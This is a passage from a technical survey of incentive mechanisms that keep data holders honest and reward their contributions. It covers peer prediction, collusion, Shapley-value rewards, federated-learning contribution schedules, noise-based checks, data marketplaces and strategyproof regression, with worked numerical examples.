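Sgn Δ(fᵢ(x), fⱼ(x)) − Sgn Δ(fᵢ(y), fⱼ(z)).

Suppose there are two labels, and both holders do better than chance and make their errors independently given the true label. Then only matching answers have positive entries. The payment is one point if the holders agree on the same question, minus one point if A's answer to one question matches B's answer to another.

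Suppose half the payments are fraudulent. A's model is right 80% of the time and B's 70%, and each is equally accurate on fraudulent and honest payments. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

Answers to different questions match half the time, so A earns 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12 per question. The table Δ has 0.06 in both matching entries and −0.06 in the other two. Here is what A would earn by reporting something else while B stays honest:

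| What A reports | Agreement on the same question | A's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Its model's answers | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Its model's answers, a fifth of them flipped at random | 0.572 | 0.072 |
| "Fraud" every time | 0.50 | 0 |
| The opposite of every answer | 0.38 | −0.12 |

Over many questions, A's average score is a weighted sum of the entries of Δ, with weights between 0 and 1 that depend on how A turns what it learned into what it reports. The sum is largest when every positive entry has a weight of 1 and every other entry has a weight of 0. Honest reporting produces exactly those weights, so it is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

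This guarantee is called informed truthfulness. A holder who reports honestly earns at least as much as with any other strategy, and more than with one that ignores what the holder has learned. A holder can sometimes lie without earning less. Suppose A can tell stolen cards from hijacked accounts but B confuses the two. A's two labels then have the same pattern of signs in the table, so A earns the same whichever it reports.

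The mediator also has to know the signs, which are obvious with two labels and competent holders but harder to guess with twenty labels. Other scores don't require this knowledge because they pay each holder an estimate of mutual information, a measure of how much one set of reports reveals about another. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) gives the example of hospitals that label medical images. A hospital gains nothing by distorting its labels, because distortion can only reduce the information they carry about another hospital's labels.

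*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) examines how many common questions this takes. It requires that independent reports earn zero on average and that no distortion can raise the expected payment. With three questions or fewer, only a payment that always averages zero meets both conditions. With four or five questions and two possible answers, the only measure that works, apart from changes of scale, is determinant mutual information, proposed by Yuqing Kong. With six or more questions, other measures also work. Shannon mutual information cannot be estimated without bias from any finite number of questions.

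Kong's measure uses the determinant of the table of joint frequencies. For A and B, that table has 0.31 in the matching entries and 0.19 in the others, so its determinant is 0.31² − 0.19² = 0.06. Flipping a fifth of A's answers multiplies the determinant by 0.6, and if A always gives the same answer, the determinant is zero.

### When accuracy itself pays

These scores measure how informative a holder's answers are, which is not always the same as how accurate they are. Liu and Wei prove that the more accurate of two classifiers earns the higher score if there are two equally common labels, the matching entries of Δ are the positive ones, and the holders' errors are independent given the truth. Under independence, A's score against B is a scaled-down version of its score against the truth:

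score against B = (1 − α − β) × score against the truth,

where α and β are B's error rates on the two labels. In the example, B's factor is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. With balanced labels, A's score against the truth is its accuracy minus one half, or 0.3, and 0.4 × 0.3 gives the 0.12 from before. Had the mediator paired A with a peer that was right 90% of the time, the same answers would have earned 0.24. A holder's income therefore depends partly on the quality of its peers.

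Without balanced labels, the ranking can reverse. Suppose only 10% of payments are fraudulent and a bank can choose between two models:

| Model | Fraud caught | False alarms among honest payments | Accuracy | Score against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 1% | 93.1% | 0.070 |
| Alert | 80% | 15% | 84.5% | 0.117 |

The cautious model makes fewer errors, so by Liu and Wei's definition it is the bank's hypothesis. Yet the bank earns more by submitting the alert one. (It may well be the more useful model, since it catches twice as much fraud, but it is not what the mediator asked for.)

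This is consistent with the theorem that honesty is best, because the proof covers only lies that follow a rule for turning the answer a holder has learned into the answer it reports, such as "flip a fifth of them". A bank that switches models also looks at the payment before deciding what to report. Aznag and colleagues similarly assume that each party uses the same reporting rule on every question. Most of the serious objections to peer prediction concern strategies that violate such restrictions.

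### Holders that coordinate

Under Correlated Agreement, banks earn zero if they all give the same constant answer. This is still an equilibrium, because if all the others answer "fraud" every time, A earns zero whatever it answers and so gains nothing by deviating. But the banks have a reason to prefer the honest equilibrium, which pays more.

The banks have no such reason if they can coordinate on something else that varies from question to question. Suppose they agree to answer "fraud" whenever the payment's reference number is odd. Their answers to the same question then always match, while their answers to different questions match only half the time. Each bank earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 without training a model, which is as much as holders with perfect models would earn and about four times A's honest score.

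Liu and Wei study how many dishonest participants the score can survive. They let a fraction γ of the holders report whatever they like and pair each honest holder with a randomly chosen peer. The honest holder's score is then its score against the truth multiplied by an average of its peers' factors. The worst that a dishonest peer can do is to reverse the answers of the best possible classifier, which makes its factor negative. Honesty stays optimal as long as the average is positive, which the theorem guarantees if

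(1 − γ)/γ > (1 − α* − β*)/(1 − α − β).

Here α and β are the error rates of the honest peers, and α* and β* are those of the best possible classifier. If the honest peers are as good as the best classifier, the mechanism tolerates any γ below half the population. If they are right 70% of the time and the best classifier is right 90% of the time, the right side is 0.8/0.4 = 2, and γ must stay below one third.

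Below the bound, dishonest peers give an honest holder no reason to become dishonest, but they can still earn more than they would by being honest. Suppose the banks that answer by reference number make up a fraction γ of a large pool in which the honest banks are right 70% of the time. A member of the group earns 0.5 when the mediator pairs it with another member and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.5γ. If it left the group and honestly used a model with 80% accuracy, it would earn 0.12(1 − γ). Staying in the group pays better once γ exceeds 0.12/0.62, or about 19%, which is well below the bound of one third.

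If a market for improvements lacks labels and the mediator settles it with participants' own reports, participants can trade first and then submit reports that make their trades look good. Liu and Wei instead settle the market with a hypothesis from a separate survey, which works if the survey's errors are independent of the market's. A trader could also answer the survey, so Liu and Wei suggest collecting several survey hypotheses and drawing one at random. When market and survey payments carry equal weight and the surveyed models are right 70% of the time, their formula implies that a trader would sacrifice at most about 13 percentage points of accuracy with ten surveyed hypotheses and about 1.3 points with a hundred.

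### Shared errors and lone discoveries

Holders can make the same mistakes without colluding. Two banks may have bought the same flawed model from a supplier, or trained on the same mislabelled public data. The score rewards any agreement between them, including shared errors. Two independent models that are each right 70% of the time earn 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08 per question, while two copies of one such model always agree and earn 1 − 0.50 = 0.50.

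A holder that knows something its peers do not has the opposite problem. Suppose A discovers that a certain kind of payment, which every other bank treats as honest, is a new type of fraud. If A correctly reports such a payment as fraud, it disagrees with B and earns nothing, and the mediator still subtracts the half point for chance agreement. If A reports "honest", it earns a point before the subtraction. A therefore scores one point less per question by telling the truth on the questions where its knowledge is most valuable to the others.

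Liu and Wei recognise this danger in an appendix about easily confused images. An expert that can tell two categories apart may report the wrong one on purpose because most of its peers confuse them. Their image-recognition tests otherwise broadly support the theory, but although random errors lower the score, deliberate errors may not if the holder knows exactly where its peers go wrong.

Correct labels for some of the questions help, if the mediator can get them. Suppose that after the reports are in, it learns the correct answers to a randomly chosen tenth of the questions and scores the reports on those questions against them. A's discovery then gains a point on each checked question and loses a point on each of the others. A checked question must count more than nine times as much as an unchecked one for A to score higher by reporting honestly. If the mediator could check half the questions,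 any extra weight on the checked ones would be enough.

### Scoring the information in a dataset

So far the mediator has seen predictions or, in the market, a model. If it can see the data themselves, it can ask how well one holder's records predict another's. Chen, Shen and Zheng pay each holder for the information that its dataset gives about all the other datasets. Let θ stand for the unknown quantities that everyone wants to learn, Dᵢ for holder i's data and D₋ᵢ for everybody else's. The score is

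log Σ p(θ | Dᵢ) × p(θ | D₋ᵢ) / p(θ),

with the sum running over the possible values of θ. It is large when the two sets of data point to the same unlikely value.

Suppose the fraud rate is either high or low, with equal odds at the start. A's records make "high" four times as likely as "low". The other banks' records will point to the correct rate with probability 0.9, so A expects them to point to "high" with probability 0.74. Its average score depends on what it submits:

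| What A submits | Odds of a high rate that the submission implies | A's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Half its evidence | 2 to 1 | 0.094 |
| All its records | 4 to 1 | 0.120 |
| All its records, each of them twice | 16 to 1 | 0.077 |
| Invented records pointing the other way | 1 to 4 | −0.382 |

The score is a logarithmic scoring rule in another form. A's dataset implies a prediction about everybody else's data, and the mediator scores that prediction. The prediction becomes overconfident if A copies records and underconfident if A withholds them.

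Chen, Shen and Zheng prove that honesty is an equilibrium if everyone accepts the same prior and the same model of how the data arise, and if the datasets are independent once θ is known. Two hospitals that treated some of the same patients would violate independence unless θ included whatever else links their records. A holder loses money by lying only if the lie changes what its data imply about θ, and only if the others' data are informative enough to reveal the difference. When θ has finitely many possible values, the others need little data. If there are two values and they produce different patterns of records, a single record from somebody else is enough in principle.

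A hospital is unlikely to join if it might end up owing money, so the mediator rescales the scores so that the worst possible score earns nothing and the best earns a full share of the budget. If the mediator in the example rejects any dataset that implies odds stronger than 16 to 1, an honest A receives 76% of a full share on average, but a bank that submits nothing informative still receives about 70%. Chen, Shen and Zheng acknowledge that someone with no data can submit fake records and be paid, and can earn more by opening more accounts. They therefore assume that the mediator can verify identities. They also concede that more accurate data does not necessarily earn more.

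When the mediator collects fresh data every day, it can delay payment by a day and compare a holder's records with the others' records from the same day and from the next. Correlated Agreement makes a similar comparison between answers to the same question and answers to different questions. The daily scheme keeps payments within fixed limits whatever the distribution of the data, which the one-off version cannot always do.

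### A hidden test set and a fair share

Rachael Sim and co-authors replace the other holders' data with a validation set, a collection of genuine cases that the mediator keeps hidden. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, the value of a dataset D is the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the hidden cases T:

v(D) = log p(T | D) − log p(T).

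This is the logarithmic rule again, but it scores holders against the truth instead of against their peers. A holder can now earn a reward for a discovery that no other holder has made, if it helps predict some of the hidden cases, and holders earn nothing by coordinating on reference numbers.

Paying each holder v of its own data would keep holders honest but be unfair, because it ignores overlap. In one of the paper's examples, the first holder has 400 records, the second has 300 records of its own, and the third has 250 records that all duplicate some of the first holder's. Scored alone, the third holder's data gets 0.135 and the second's gets 0.131. But adding the second holder's data to the first's gives a total value of 0.165, while adding the third's gives only 0.147.

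Sim and colleagues therefore pay each holder its Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory that averages how much a holder adds when it joins, over every possible order of joining. The second holder then earns 0.049 and the third 0.042. With only two holders, Chen, Shen and Zheng's score always pays both the same, since their datasets reveal equally much about each other. But the Shapley value pays 0.098 to a holder with 400 records and 0.066 to one with 300.

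Making the reward depend on other holders' data could have spoiled the incentive to be honest. It doesn't, because each step in the average has the form

v(the others' data together with i's) − v(the others' data).

Holder i cannot influence the second term. If the others are honest, it maximises the first by being honest too, and the same is true for an average of such terms. The Shapley values also add up to the value of all the data together, which is highest on average when everyone is honest, so the group cannot earn more in a dishonest equilibrium. Fairness makes the scheme somewhat less robust. Paying a holder for its own data alone makes honesty its best choice whatever the others submit, but the Shapley payment guarantees this only if the others are honest.

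The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Holders must agree on a Bayesian model, including the prior and how each dataset relates to the common parameters. The model can allow for some differences between datasets, so a hospital with noisier measurements can declare the noise instead of altering its data to look like everyone else's. But the proof does not cover ordinary neural networks, which are trained to minimise a loss and do not compute probabilities from an agreed model. The mediator also needs the raw data, and Sim and colleagues leave federated learning to future work.

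Holders must not know the validation set, because a holder that did could discard records that do not help on it. They must also all believe that the set comes from the population they are trying to learn about. Each holder may submit only one dataset, because a holder that could pose as several would be able to raise its total Shapley value. Among hospitals or banks, checking business registration numbers might enforce this limit.

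Scoring accuracy instead of log-probability weakens the incentive for honesty. A holder could then plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, and lose no reward as long as the most likely answer on each hidden case stayed the same. Capping rewards to fit a budget also weakens the incentive, because a manipulated dataset that reaches the cap earns as much as an honest one that does. The mediator can scale rewards down safely only if it fixes the scale before it sees the data.

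If the mediator has no genuine cases of its own, it can randomly split each holder's submission into training and validation records and score each holder on the others' validation records. It has to exclude the holder's own validation records, because otherwise the holder could raise its reward by submitting records that predict one another well. Honesty is again an equilibrium and the rewards remain nearly fair, but a discovery that has no bearing on the other holders' records once more earns nothing.

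## Making holders collect data and contribute it, with better models as the reward

A holder that joins a pool usually wants a better model more than money, so a mediator can use the model itself as the reward. Ordinary federated learning misses this opportunity by giving every holder the same model, however little each contributed.

### Why holders stop collecting

In the earlier example, holders estimate a mean from samples with variance 100, at a cost of 0.25 per sample. Suppose there are now 25 holders. If the pool already contains N samples, one more lowers each holder's expected squared error by about 100/N², which exceeds the cost only until N reaches 20. A holder that expects 12 samples from the others therefore collects 8, and one that expects 20 collects none. Chen and colleagues show that the pool is in equilibrium only when it contains 20 samples in total, as many as one holder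 would collect alone.

| | Samples collected in all | Expected squared error for each holder | Total loss of all 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone | 500 | 5 | 250 |
| Holders pool, and each collects what suits it | 20 | 5 | 130 |
| Holders pool, and each collects 4 | 100 | 1 | 50 |

Pooling saves the holders money but gives nobody a better estimate. If more holders join, they still collect only 20 samples in total, although the ideal number keeps growing.

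Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, prove that when costs differ, only the holder with the lowest cost collects any data, and it collects as much as it would have alone. For instance, holders who pay 0.36 per sample would each collect about 17 samples alone, so they collect none when the lowest-cost holder shares its 20. Karimireddy and colleagues imagine a law that makes developers of self-driving cars share their driving data. The developers would respond by collecting less, until each used about as much data as before the law. If a task is too expensive for any one developer, nobody would collect data for it even with sharing.

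### When holders have different data

In these examples, a sample is worth the same no matter who supplies it. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) drops this assumption. In its tests on handwritten characters, a classifier trained on a fixed number of samples worked better for a holder as the share from that holder's own data increased.

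Suppose two hospitals each want to be 95% sure of getting a model that errs on at most 1% of their own patients. There are two diseases, and one labelled case is enough to learn to recognise either. At hospital A, 98% of patients have the first disease and 2% have the second. At hospital B, the proportions are reversed. If each hospital contributes one record, the pool has a 96% chance of covering both diseases. If B contributes nothing, A needs 149 records to be 95% sure of including its rare disease. Both outcomes are equilibria, because in each one neither hospital can contribute fewer records and still meet its target, and neither needs to contribute more.

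The hospitals in this example might at least settle on the cheap equilibrium. Procaccia and colleagues construct other cases in which even the cheapest equilibrium costs many times more than cooperation, and the ratio grows without limit as holders demand greater accuracy. Sometimes no equilibrium exists unless holders choose their contributions at random. According to Procaccia and colleagues, Blum, Haghtalab, Phillips and Shao found both problems in 2021, in a related game where each holder cares about accuracy on its own data.

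Procaccia and colleagues propose a planner that tells each holder how many records to contribute. To set these quotas, the planner needs to know only how often each pair of candidate models would disagree on each holder's data, not the records themselves. A holder could misreport these figures to get a smaller quota, so the planner reimburses each holder for exactly what its records cost. The holder then cares only about whether the model meets the holder's own target, and describing its data accurately helps the planner ensure this. They present honesty as a dominant strategy, although one holder's target can still be missed if another has promised records it does not have.

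The planner needs outside money or entry fees to pay for the records. It also has to verify that holders supply their quotas, and Procaccia and colleagues suggest doing this with cryptographic proofs and auditable records.

### A model that improves with the contribution

Karimireddy and colleagues avoid payments by giving each holder a model whose accuracy depends on its contribution. Let a(m) be the accuracy that m records can produce and c the cost of a record, measured in units of accuracy. A holder working alone maximises a(m) − cm, so it stops at the amount m* where one more record would add exactly c to its accuracy. The mediator announces this schedule:

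- A holder that contributes up to m* records gets a model no better than it could have trained on those records alone.
- Each record beyond m* raises the accuracy of the holder's model by slightly more than c.
- Once the holder's accuracy reaches that of a model trained on everybody's records, the holder gets that full model.

(The mediator can make a weaker model by training on fewer records or by adding noise.)

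Each record beyond m* now earns slightly more than it costs, so the holder keeps contributing until it gets the full model. If M is the total number of records, its contribution m therefore satisfies

a(M) − cm = a(m*) − cm*,

apart from the small margin in the schedule. Rearranging gives

m = m* + (a(M) − a(m*))/c.

The mediator can thus draw out extra records until their cost uses up the holder's whole gain in accuracy.

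For a concrete figure, Karimireddy and colleagues use the curve a(m) = A − 2√(k/m), where A is the best achievable accuracy and k measures the difficulty of the task. Suppose A is 0.95, k is 10 and c is 0.0001. A bank working alone collects 1,000 records and reaches an accuracy of 75%. With n banks, each contributes x times as many records as it would alone, where x is the largest solution of x + 2/√(nx) = 3:

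| Banks | Records from each | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 75.0% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 85.0% |
| 4 | 2,347 | 88.5% |
| 10 | 2,608 | 91.1% |
| No limit | 3,000 | 95.0% |

With this curve, no bank contributes more than three times what it would collect alone, because accuracy cannot rise above A. In an ordinary pool, the ten banks would have collected 1,000 records in total and all stayed at 75% accuracy.

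The banks gain almost nothing. Alone, each bank had an accuracy of 0.75 at a cost of 0.10, for a net gain of 0.65. In the pool of ten, each has an accuracy of 0.911 at a cost of 0.261, which leaves the same net gain. The benefit goes to the banks' customers, who get the better model.

The schedule can also produce a model when no bank would train one alone. If each record cost 0.005, a bank working alone would lose however many records it collected, but ten banks could contribute about 158 records each and reach 79%. Karimireddy and colleagues give a higher limit on the cost a lone holder can bear, but it conflicts with their own payoff formula. Contributing nothing remains an equilibrium because an empty pool offers no reward, so the mediator may have to start the pool with some of its own data.

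The mediator has to know the accuracy curve and what each holder pays for a record. Karimireddy and colleagues also design a schedule for when only the holders know their costs, which gets them to reveal those costs at some loss to the mediator. They assume throughout that the mediator counts contributions correctly, but it receives the raw records and treats every one as genuine, so a bank could invent 2,608 records and get nearly the full model without collecting any data. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that the mediator would need some way to verify the data.

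### Noise in proportion to the discrepancy

Chen and colleagues make the reward depend on what a report contains instead of how long it is. With the 25 holders who estimate a mean, their mediator asks each one to collect four samples. It then deals with each holder's report in turn:

1. It draws four of the other holders' 96 samples at random, to use as a check.
2. It compares their average with the average of the holder's report.
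3. It adds random noise to each of the remaining 92 samples. The variance of the noise is α² times the squared difference between the two averages.
4. It gives the holder the four clean samples, the 92 noisy ones and the variance of the noise.

The holder combines these with its own samples and gives the noisy ones less weight. The mediator sets α so that a holder's total loss is lowest when it collects exactly four samples. For 25 holders α is about 2.4, and Chen and colleagues' formulas then give these results for one holder when the other 24 are honest:

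| What the holder does | Expected squared error | Collection cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects 4 samples and reports them | 2.7 | 1.00 | 3.7 |
| Collects 8 samples and reports them | 2.1 | 2.00 | 4.1 |
| Collects 1 and invents 3 more with the same average | 4.8 | 0.25 | 5.1 |
| Collects none and invents 4 | up to 25 | 0 | up to 25 |

A holder that pads out its one sample saves 0.75 in costs, but its average tends to lie further from the check, and it loses more from the extra noise than it saves. In the last row, the invented average could be so far from the truth that the noisy samples become worthless, leaving the holder with only the four clean ones.

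Chen and colleagues prove that it is an equilibrium for holders to collect the recommended number of samples and report them honestly. Each holder also does at least as well as it would alone, and the total loss is at most twice the minimum. In the example, the total loss is about 92 and the minimum is 50. Most of the difference comes from noise that honest holders receive because two honest averages of four samples differ by chance. Under Karimireddy and colleagues' schedule, by contrast, the mediator never has to hand out a weakened model in equilibrium.

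The proof must also allow for holders that process the returned data cleverly. If the mediator expected them to take a simple average, it would add less noise to keep their errors down. A holder could then use the weighted average, get a better estimate than the mediator had planned for, and collect fewer samples. Chen and colleagues therefore design the noise for holders that use the best possible estimator. They show that the total loss can come arbitrarily close to the minimum if holders have to accept an estimate the mediator computes, as when a server installs a finished model on their devices.

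The guarantee allows other equilibria. For example, if all the holders add the same constant to their samples and subtract it from their final estimates, the mediator sees no discrepancy and nobody is worse off.

### Holders with different costs and abilities

A hospital may see many patients with one disease and none with another. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models holders who estimate several means at once and have different costs for sampling each one. The cost is infinite if a holder cannot collect that kind of data. Each holder can collect the data that is cheapest for it to sample and, in exchange, receive data that would have been expensive to collect itself.

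The benchmark is now the lowest total loss that leaves nobody worse off than working alone. Without this condition, if one of the 25 holders had slightly lower costs than the rest, the best plan for the group would have that holder collect all 100 samples. It would lose 1 + 25 = 26, compared with 10 if it worked alone, so it would refuse to join.

This plan can still assign most of the data collection to a few holders with low costs, leaving the mediator too few samples from the others to check those holders' data against. Clinton, Chen and colleagues adjust the plan so that some holders with higher costs collect more. The mediator can then use noise as before to keep holders honest.

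With m holders, the total loss in the honest equilibrium is at most √m times the benchmark. This guarantee is weak because 25 holders with equal costs would lose only √25 = 5 times the minimum if they didn't cooperate at all. If sharing each kind of data separately would already benefit every holder, the loss is at most eight times the benchmark, which is a tighter bound only when there are more than 64 holders. But for some combinations of costs, every equilibrium of every mechanism has a total loss on the order of √m times the benchmark.

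### Comparing whole distributions

Both mechanisms compare averages, which works for normally distributed data. With other kinds of data, a holder may be able to match the average using records that are wrong in other respects. Clinton and colleagues instead compare whole distributions, using a method based on the classical Cramér–von Mises two-sample test.

Suppose the records are payment amounts. For each holder, the mediator draws one payment at random from the other holders' records, say 120 euros, and finds that 62% of their remaining payments are no larger. It then uses the holder's report to predict this percentage. If the prediction is 60%, the holder's loss is

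(0.60 − 0.62)² = 0.0004.

This is the quadratic scoring rule again. The mediator makes the best prediction that the reported records allow, so a holder that alters its records can only make the prediction worse on average. Honesty is an exact equilibrium for any distribution, provided that everyone's data come from the same source and the mediator knows the right prior. More genuine records also lower the expected loss if they add information. In a pool without money, the mediator can use the loss to decide how much of the others' data goes into each holder's model.

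A mediator seldom has a sensible prior for text or images, so Clinton and colleagues also offer a version that doesn't need one. The mediator combines the holder's records with some of the others' records and uses the percentage in the combined set as its prediction. For text and images, a neural network first turns each item into several hundred numbers, and the mediator applies the test to each number.

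Clinton and colleagues prove that in this version no lie can lower a holder's expected loss by more than

¼ × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two sets that the mediator compares. With 25,000 records in each, the bound is only 0.00002. But an honest holder's entire expected loss never exceeds this bound either. Since a loss cannot be negative, no lie could possibly save more, so the theorem does not show that honesty beats a skilful fabrication.

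The experiments are better evidence for this version. When a holder with 2,500 genuine questions from a reading-comprehension dataset added 2,500 fakes written by a one-billion-parameter language model, its average loss rose from 0.00003 to 0.0005. When a holder with 1,000 photographs of flowers added 1,000 generated images, its loss rose from 0.0002 to 0.0032. Three standard methods tested for comparison also penalised these fakes. In a simulation with yes-or-no data, however, each of them rewarded at least one simple fabrication, while the version with a prior penalised both fabrications tried. The text and image experiments each used one small generator and one method of cheating, so a stronger generator might produce fakes that pass the test.

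### Why honest collection cannot be a dominant strategy

The guarantees against fabrication in these mechanisms hold only in equilibrium. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, prove that a data market cannot offer a stronger guarantee. In their market, a broker asks contributors to collect samples, sells the samples to buyers who want to estimate a mean, and passes the buyers' money to the contributors. Under any mechanism, if each contributor has a dominant strategy and follows it, no contributor collects any data.

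The proof considers the case where all the other contributors send invented records, since a dominant strategy has to be best even then. Nothing the broker receives from them depends on the true mean. Suppose the remaining contributor collects n real samples and bases its report on them. It doesn't know the true mean, so it judges this strategy by its expected payment in the worst case. It could instead generate n fake samples from a normal distribution with any mean it likes and prepare its report in the same way. On average, the broker would pay it as much as for real samples from that distribution, which is at least as much as in the worst case, and the contributor would save the cost of collecting. Collecting is therefore not its best response, so no strategy that involves collecting can be dominant.

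The argument no longer works if even one other contributor sends genuine records. Those records do depend on the true mean, so invented samples with the wrong mean will tend to differ from them. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy show that a single genuine sample is enough for an honest equilibrium. Their broker asks the cheapest contributor for N samples and the second-cheapest for one. It then deducts from the first contributor's payment the squared difference between the two averages, multiplied by cN²/σ², where c is the contributor's cost per sample and σ² is the variance of the data. If the contributor collects n samples, its collection cost plus the part of the expected deduction that it can influence comes to

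cn + cN²/n,

which is lowest when n = N. The total value created falls short of the ideal only by the extra cost of buying one sample from the second contributor, and no mechanism with an honest equilibrium can do better.

However, a single sample is a very noisy check. If the broker asks the first contributor for 99 samples, the deduction has a standard deviation of about 141 times the cost of collecting them. The contributor could easily end up owing the broker money, which Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy allow. As with the bets on correlated signals, a small firm might be unable to bear the risk. If several contributors share the lowest cost, the broker can reduce the risk by dividing the work evenly among them.

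In another equilibrium, the two contributors agree to send invented samples with the same average. They would have no collection costs and face no deduction, so both would earn more than by being honest. Holders rewarded with better estimates instead of money have less reason to do this, because a pool of invented samples would be useless to them.

Pools without payments face a similar limit. Clinton, Chen and colleagues prove that if a mechanism gives every holder a dominant strategy, each holder's loss is at least half of what it would be working alone. In the example with 25 holders, this means a loss of at least 5, compared with 3.7 in the honest equilibrium of the noise mechanism.

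### When the mediator sees only predictions

The mechanisms here that deter fabrication all compare raw records, which the mediator doesn't have if holders send only predictions. Hu and colleagues' scheme for this setting rewards holders fairly and limits what they can lose by joining, but it does not guarantee honest predictions. To get that assurance, a mediator would have to add another incentive, such as peer prediction.

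## When each holder wants the common model to fit its own cases

Most of the mechanisms so far treat everyone's data as samples from one source, so all the holders want the same answer. But holders with different data may want different answers. For example, the bank that reported 20 did so to raise the common average from 10.4 to 12.

Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, give the example of the clothing chain Zara, which predicted weekly demand partly from its store managers' requests. The managers' pay depended largely on sales in their own stores. The system's designers believed managers often asked for more than they needed when a popular item was scarce.

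### The mean and the median

Suppose three holders' best values are 2, 4 and 9, and each wants the common value to be as close as possible to its own. If the mediator takes the mean of honest reports, the common value is 5. The third holder can report 21 instead and get 9. The first could then report −19 to bring the mean down to 2, the third could respond with 42, and so on without end.

If the mediator accepts only reports between 0 and 10, the holders can settle on reports of 0, 2 and 10, all of them untruthful. The mean is then 4, and no holder gains by changing its report.

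Taking the median of honest reports also gives 4. The third holder cannot raise it, because any report above 4 leaves the median unchanged and any report below 4 lowers it. Similarly, the first holder cannot lower it, and the second already has what it wants. Honesty is a dominant strategy, and the mediator needs only the three numbers.

The median is somewhat less accurate than the mean if the mediator cares about squared error. In the example, the total squared error is 29 with the median and 26 with the mean. The gap is wider if 51 holders want 0 and 50 want 1. The median is then 0, and the total is 50, compared with about 25 for the mean.

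### Fitting a model by absolute error

The median is the number with the smallest total absolute distance from the reports. Dekel and colleagues extend this idea from a single number to a whole model. Each holder has one case, with an input xᵢ that the mediator knows and an answer yᵢ that only the holder knows. The mediator chooses the model f that minimises

|f(x₁) − y₁| + |f(x₂) − y₂| + … + |f(xₙ) − yₙ|.

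If each holder cares only about the error on its own case, honesty is a dominant strategy. Groups cannot gain by lying together either, since any joint lie that helps one member hurts another. The theorem covers straight lines, linear models with many inputs and any other convex class of models, meaning a class that contains every weighted average of its members. It requires the mediator to break ties by a fixed rule.

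Exaggeration fails because it does not move the fitted line. Suppose the line passes below a holder's answer, and the holder raises its report by 10. The total error rises by exactly 10 for every line that passes below the holder's true answer, including the current line and all the lines close to it. So there is still no nearby line with a lower total error than the current one. Because the total error is convex, no line farther away has a lower total error either, and the fit stays the same. The holder can move the line only by reporting an answer below it, and then the line moves away from the holder's true answer.

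Squared error removes this protection because a more distant report has more influence on the line. Dekel and colleagues prove that a holder can gain by misreporting under any convex loss whose slope grows without limit, unless the class of models is so flexible that it can fit every holder perfectly. A loss that grows more slowly than absolute error can also reward misreporting. With answers of 1, 2, 4 and 6, the constant that minimises the sum of the square roots of the distances is 2. If the last holder reports 4 instead of 6, the constant becomes 4, which is closer to its true answer, so the holder gains by understating it.

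### Holders with many cases

Using absolute error is not enough to keep a holder honest when it has many cases, such as a bank or hospital with thousands. Suppose the mediator fits a constant to two holders' answers and breaks ties in favour of the smaller number. One holder has answers 1, 1 and 0, and the other has 0, 0 and 1. The mediator chooses 0, which gives the first holder an average error of 2/3. If that holder reports its 0 as a 1, the mediator chooses 1 and the holder's average error on its true answers falls to 1/3.

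VCG payments would restore honesty. For cases where holders cannot pay one another, Dekel and colleagues propose a procedure called project-and-fit. For each holder, the mediator first finds the model that best fits that holder's answers and replaces the answers with the model's predictions. It then fits the common model to all the holders' predictions by minimizing absolute error. In the example, the mediator would itself change the first holder's answers to 1, 1 and 1, so the holder has no need to lie.

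Project-and-fit is truthful for constants and for lines through the origin with one input, but its total absolute error can approach three times the minimum. Suppose 101 holders have 101 cases each. Each of 51 holders has 51 answers of 1 and 50 of 0, and the other 50 holders have only 0s. Most holders favour 1, so the mediator chooses 1, although only 2,601 of the 10,201 answers are 1. The total error is 7,600, compared with 2,601 if it had chosen 0. Dekel and colleagues prove that no truthful mechanism without payments can guarantee a factor below three.

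Even this guarantee fails for a line with both a slope and an intercept. One holder has the points (0, 0) and (4, 1), and another has (1, 1) and (2, 0). Project-and-fit returns the line y = x/4, which gives the second holder an average error of 5/8. If the second holder reports (2, 0) as (2, 1), the common line becomes y = 1 and its average error on its true points falls to 1/2. Dekel and colleagues conjecture that when linear models have two or more coefficients and each holder has at least three cases, any truthful mechanism that can produce every model in the class must let one holder decide. That holder's choice can be arbitrarily bad for the group.

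In all of these results, the mediator knows the inputs and how many cases each holder has. A holder can lie only about the answers, so the theorems do not cover invented cases. If the cases are a large random sample of those the holder cares about, the guarantees still hold approximately, and a holder can gain only a little by lying.

### What honesty costs in squared error

Many engineers want low squared error, but they may still fit by absolute error to keep holders honest. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) bounds the worst-case squared error of the best deterministic truthful rule between 2 and n times the minimum, where n is the number of holders and each holder has one case. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* that the exact factor is d + 1, where d is the number of coefficients in the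 model.

Their rule minimises the weighted sum of absolute errors. A case gets a larger weight when the model can more easily adjust its prediction for that case. The weights depend only on the public inputs, so no holder can influence them. The squared error has two parts. The first is the same for every model in the class and cannot exceed the smallest squared error any model in the class can achieve. The weights keep the second below d times that minimum. When the model is a constant, d is 1, all the weights are equal and the rule gives the median.

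A lottery can do better if holders judge the result by absolute error. To fit a constant, the mediator flips a coin and uses either the mean of the reports or the report of one holder drawn at random. In the example with 2, 4 and 9, suppose the third holder adds 3 to its report. The mean moves 1 closer to 9, which lowers the holder's expected error by 0.5 because the mediator uses the mean half the time. But one time in six the mediator uses the holder's own report, which is now 3 too high. This raises the expected error by 0.5, so the holder gains nothing by exaggerating.

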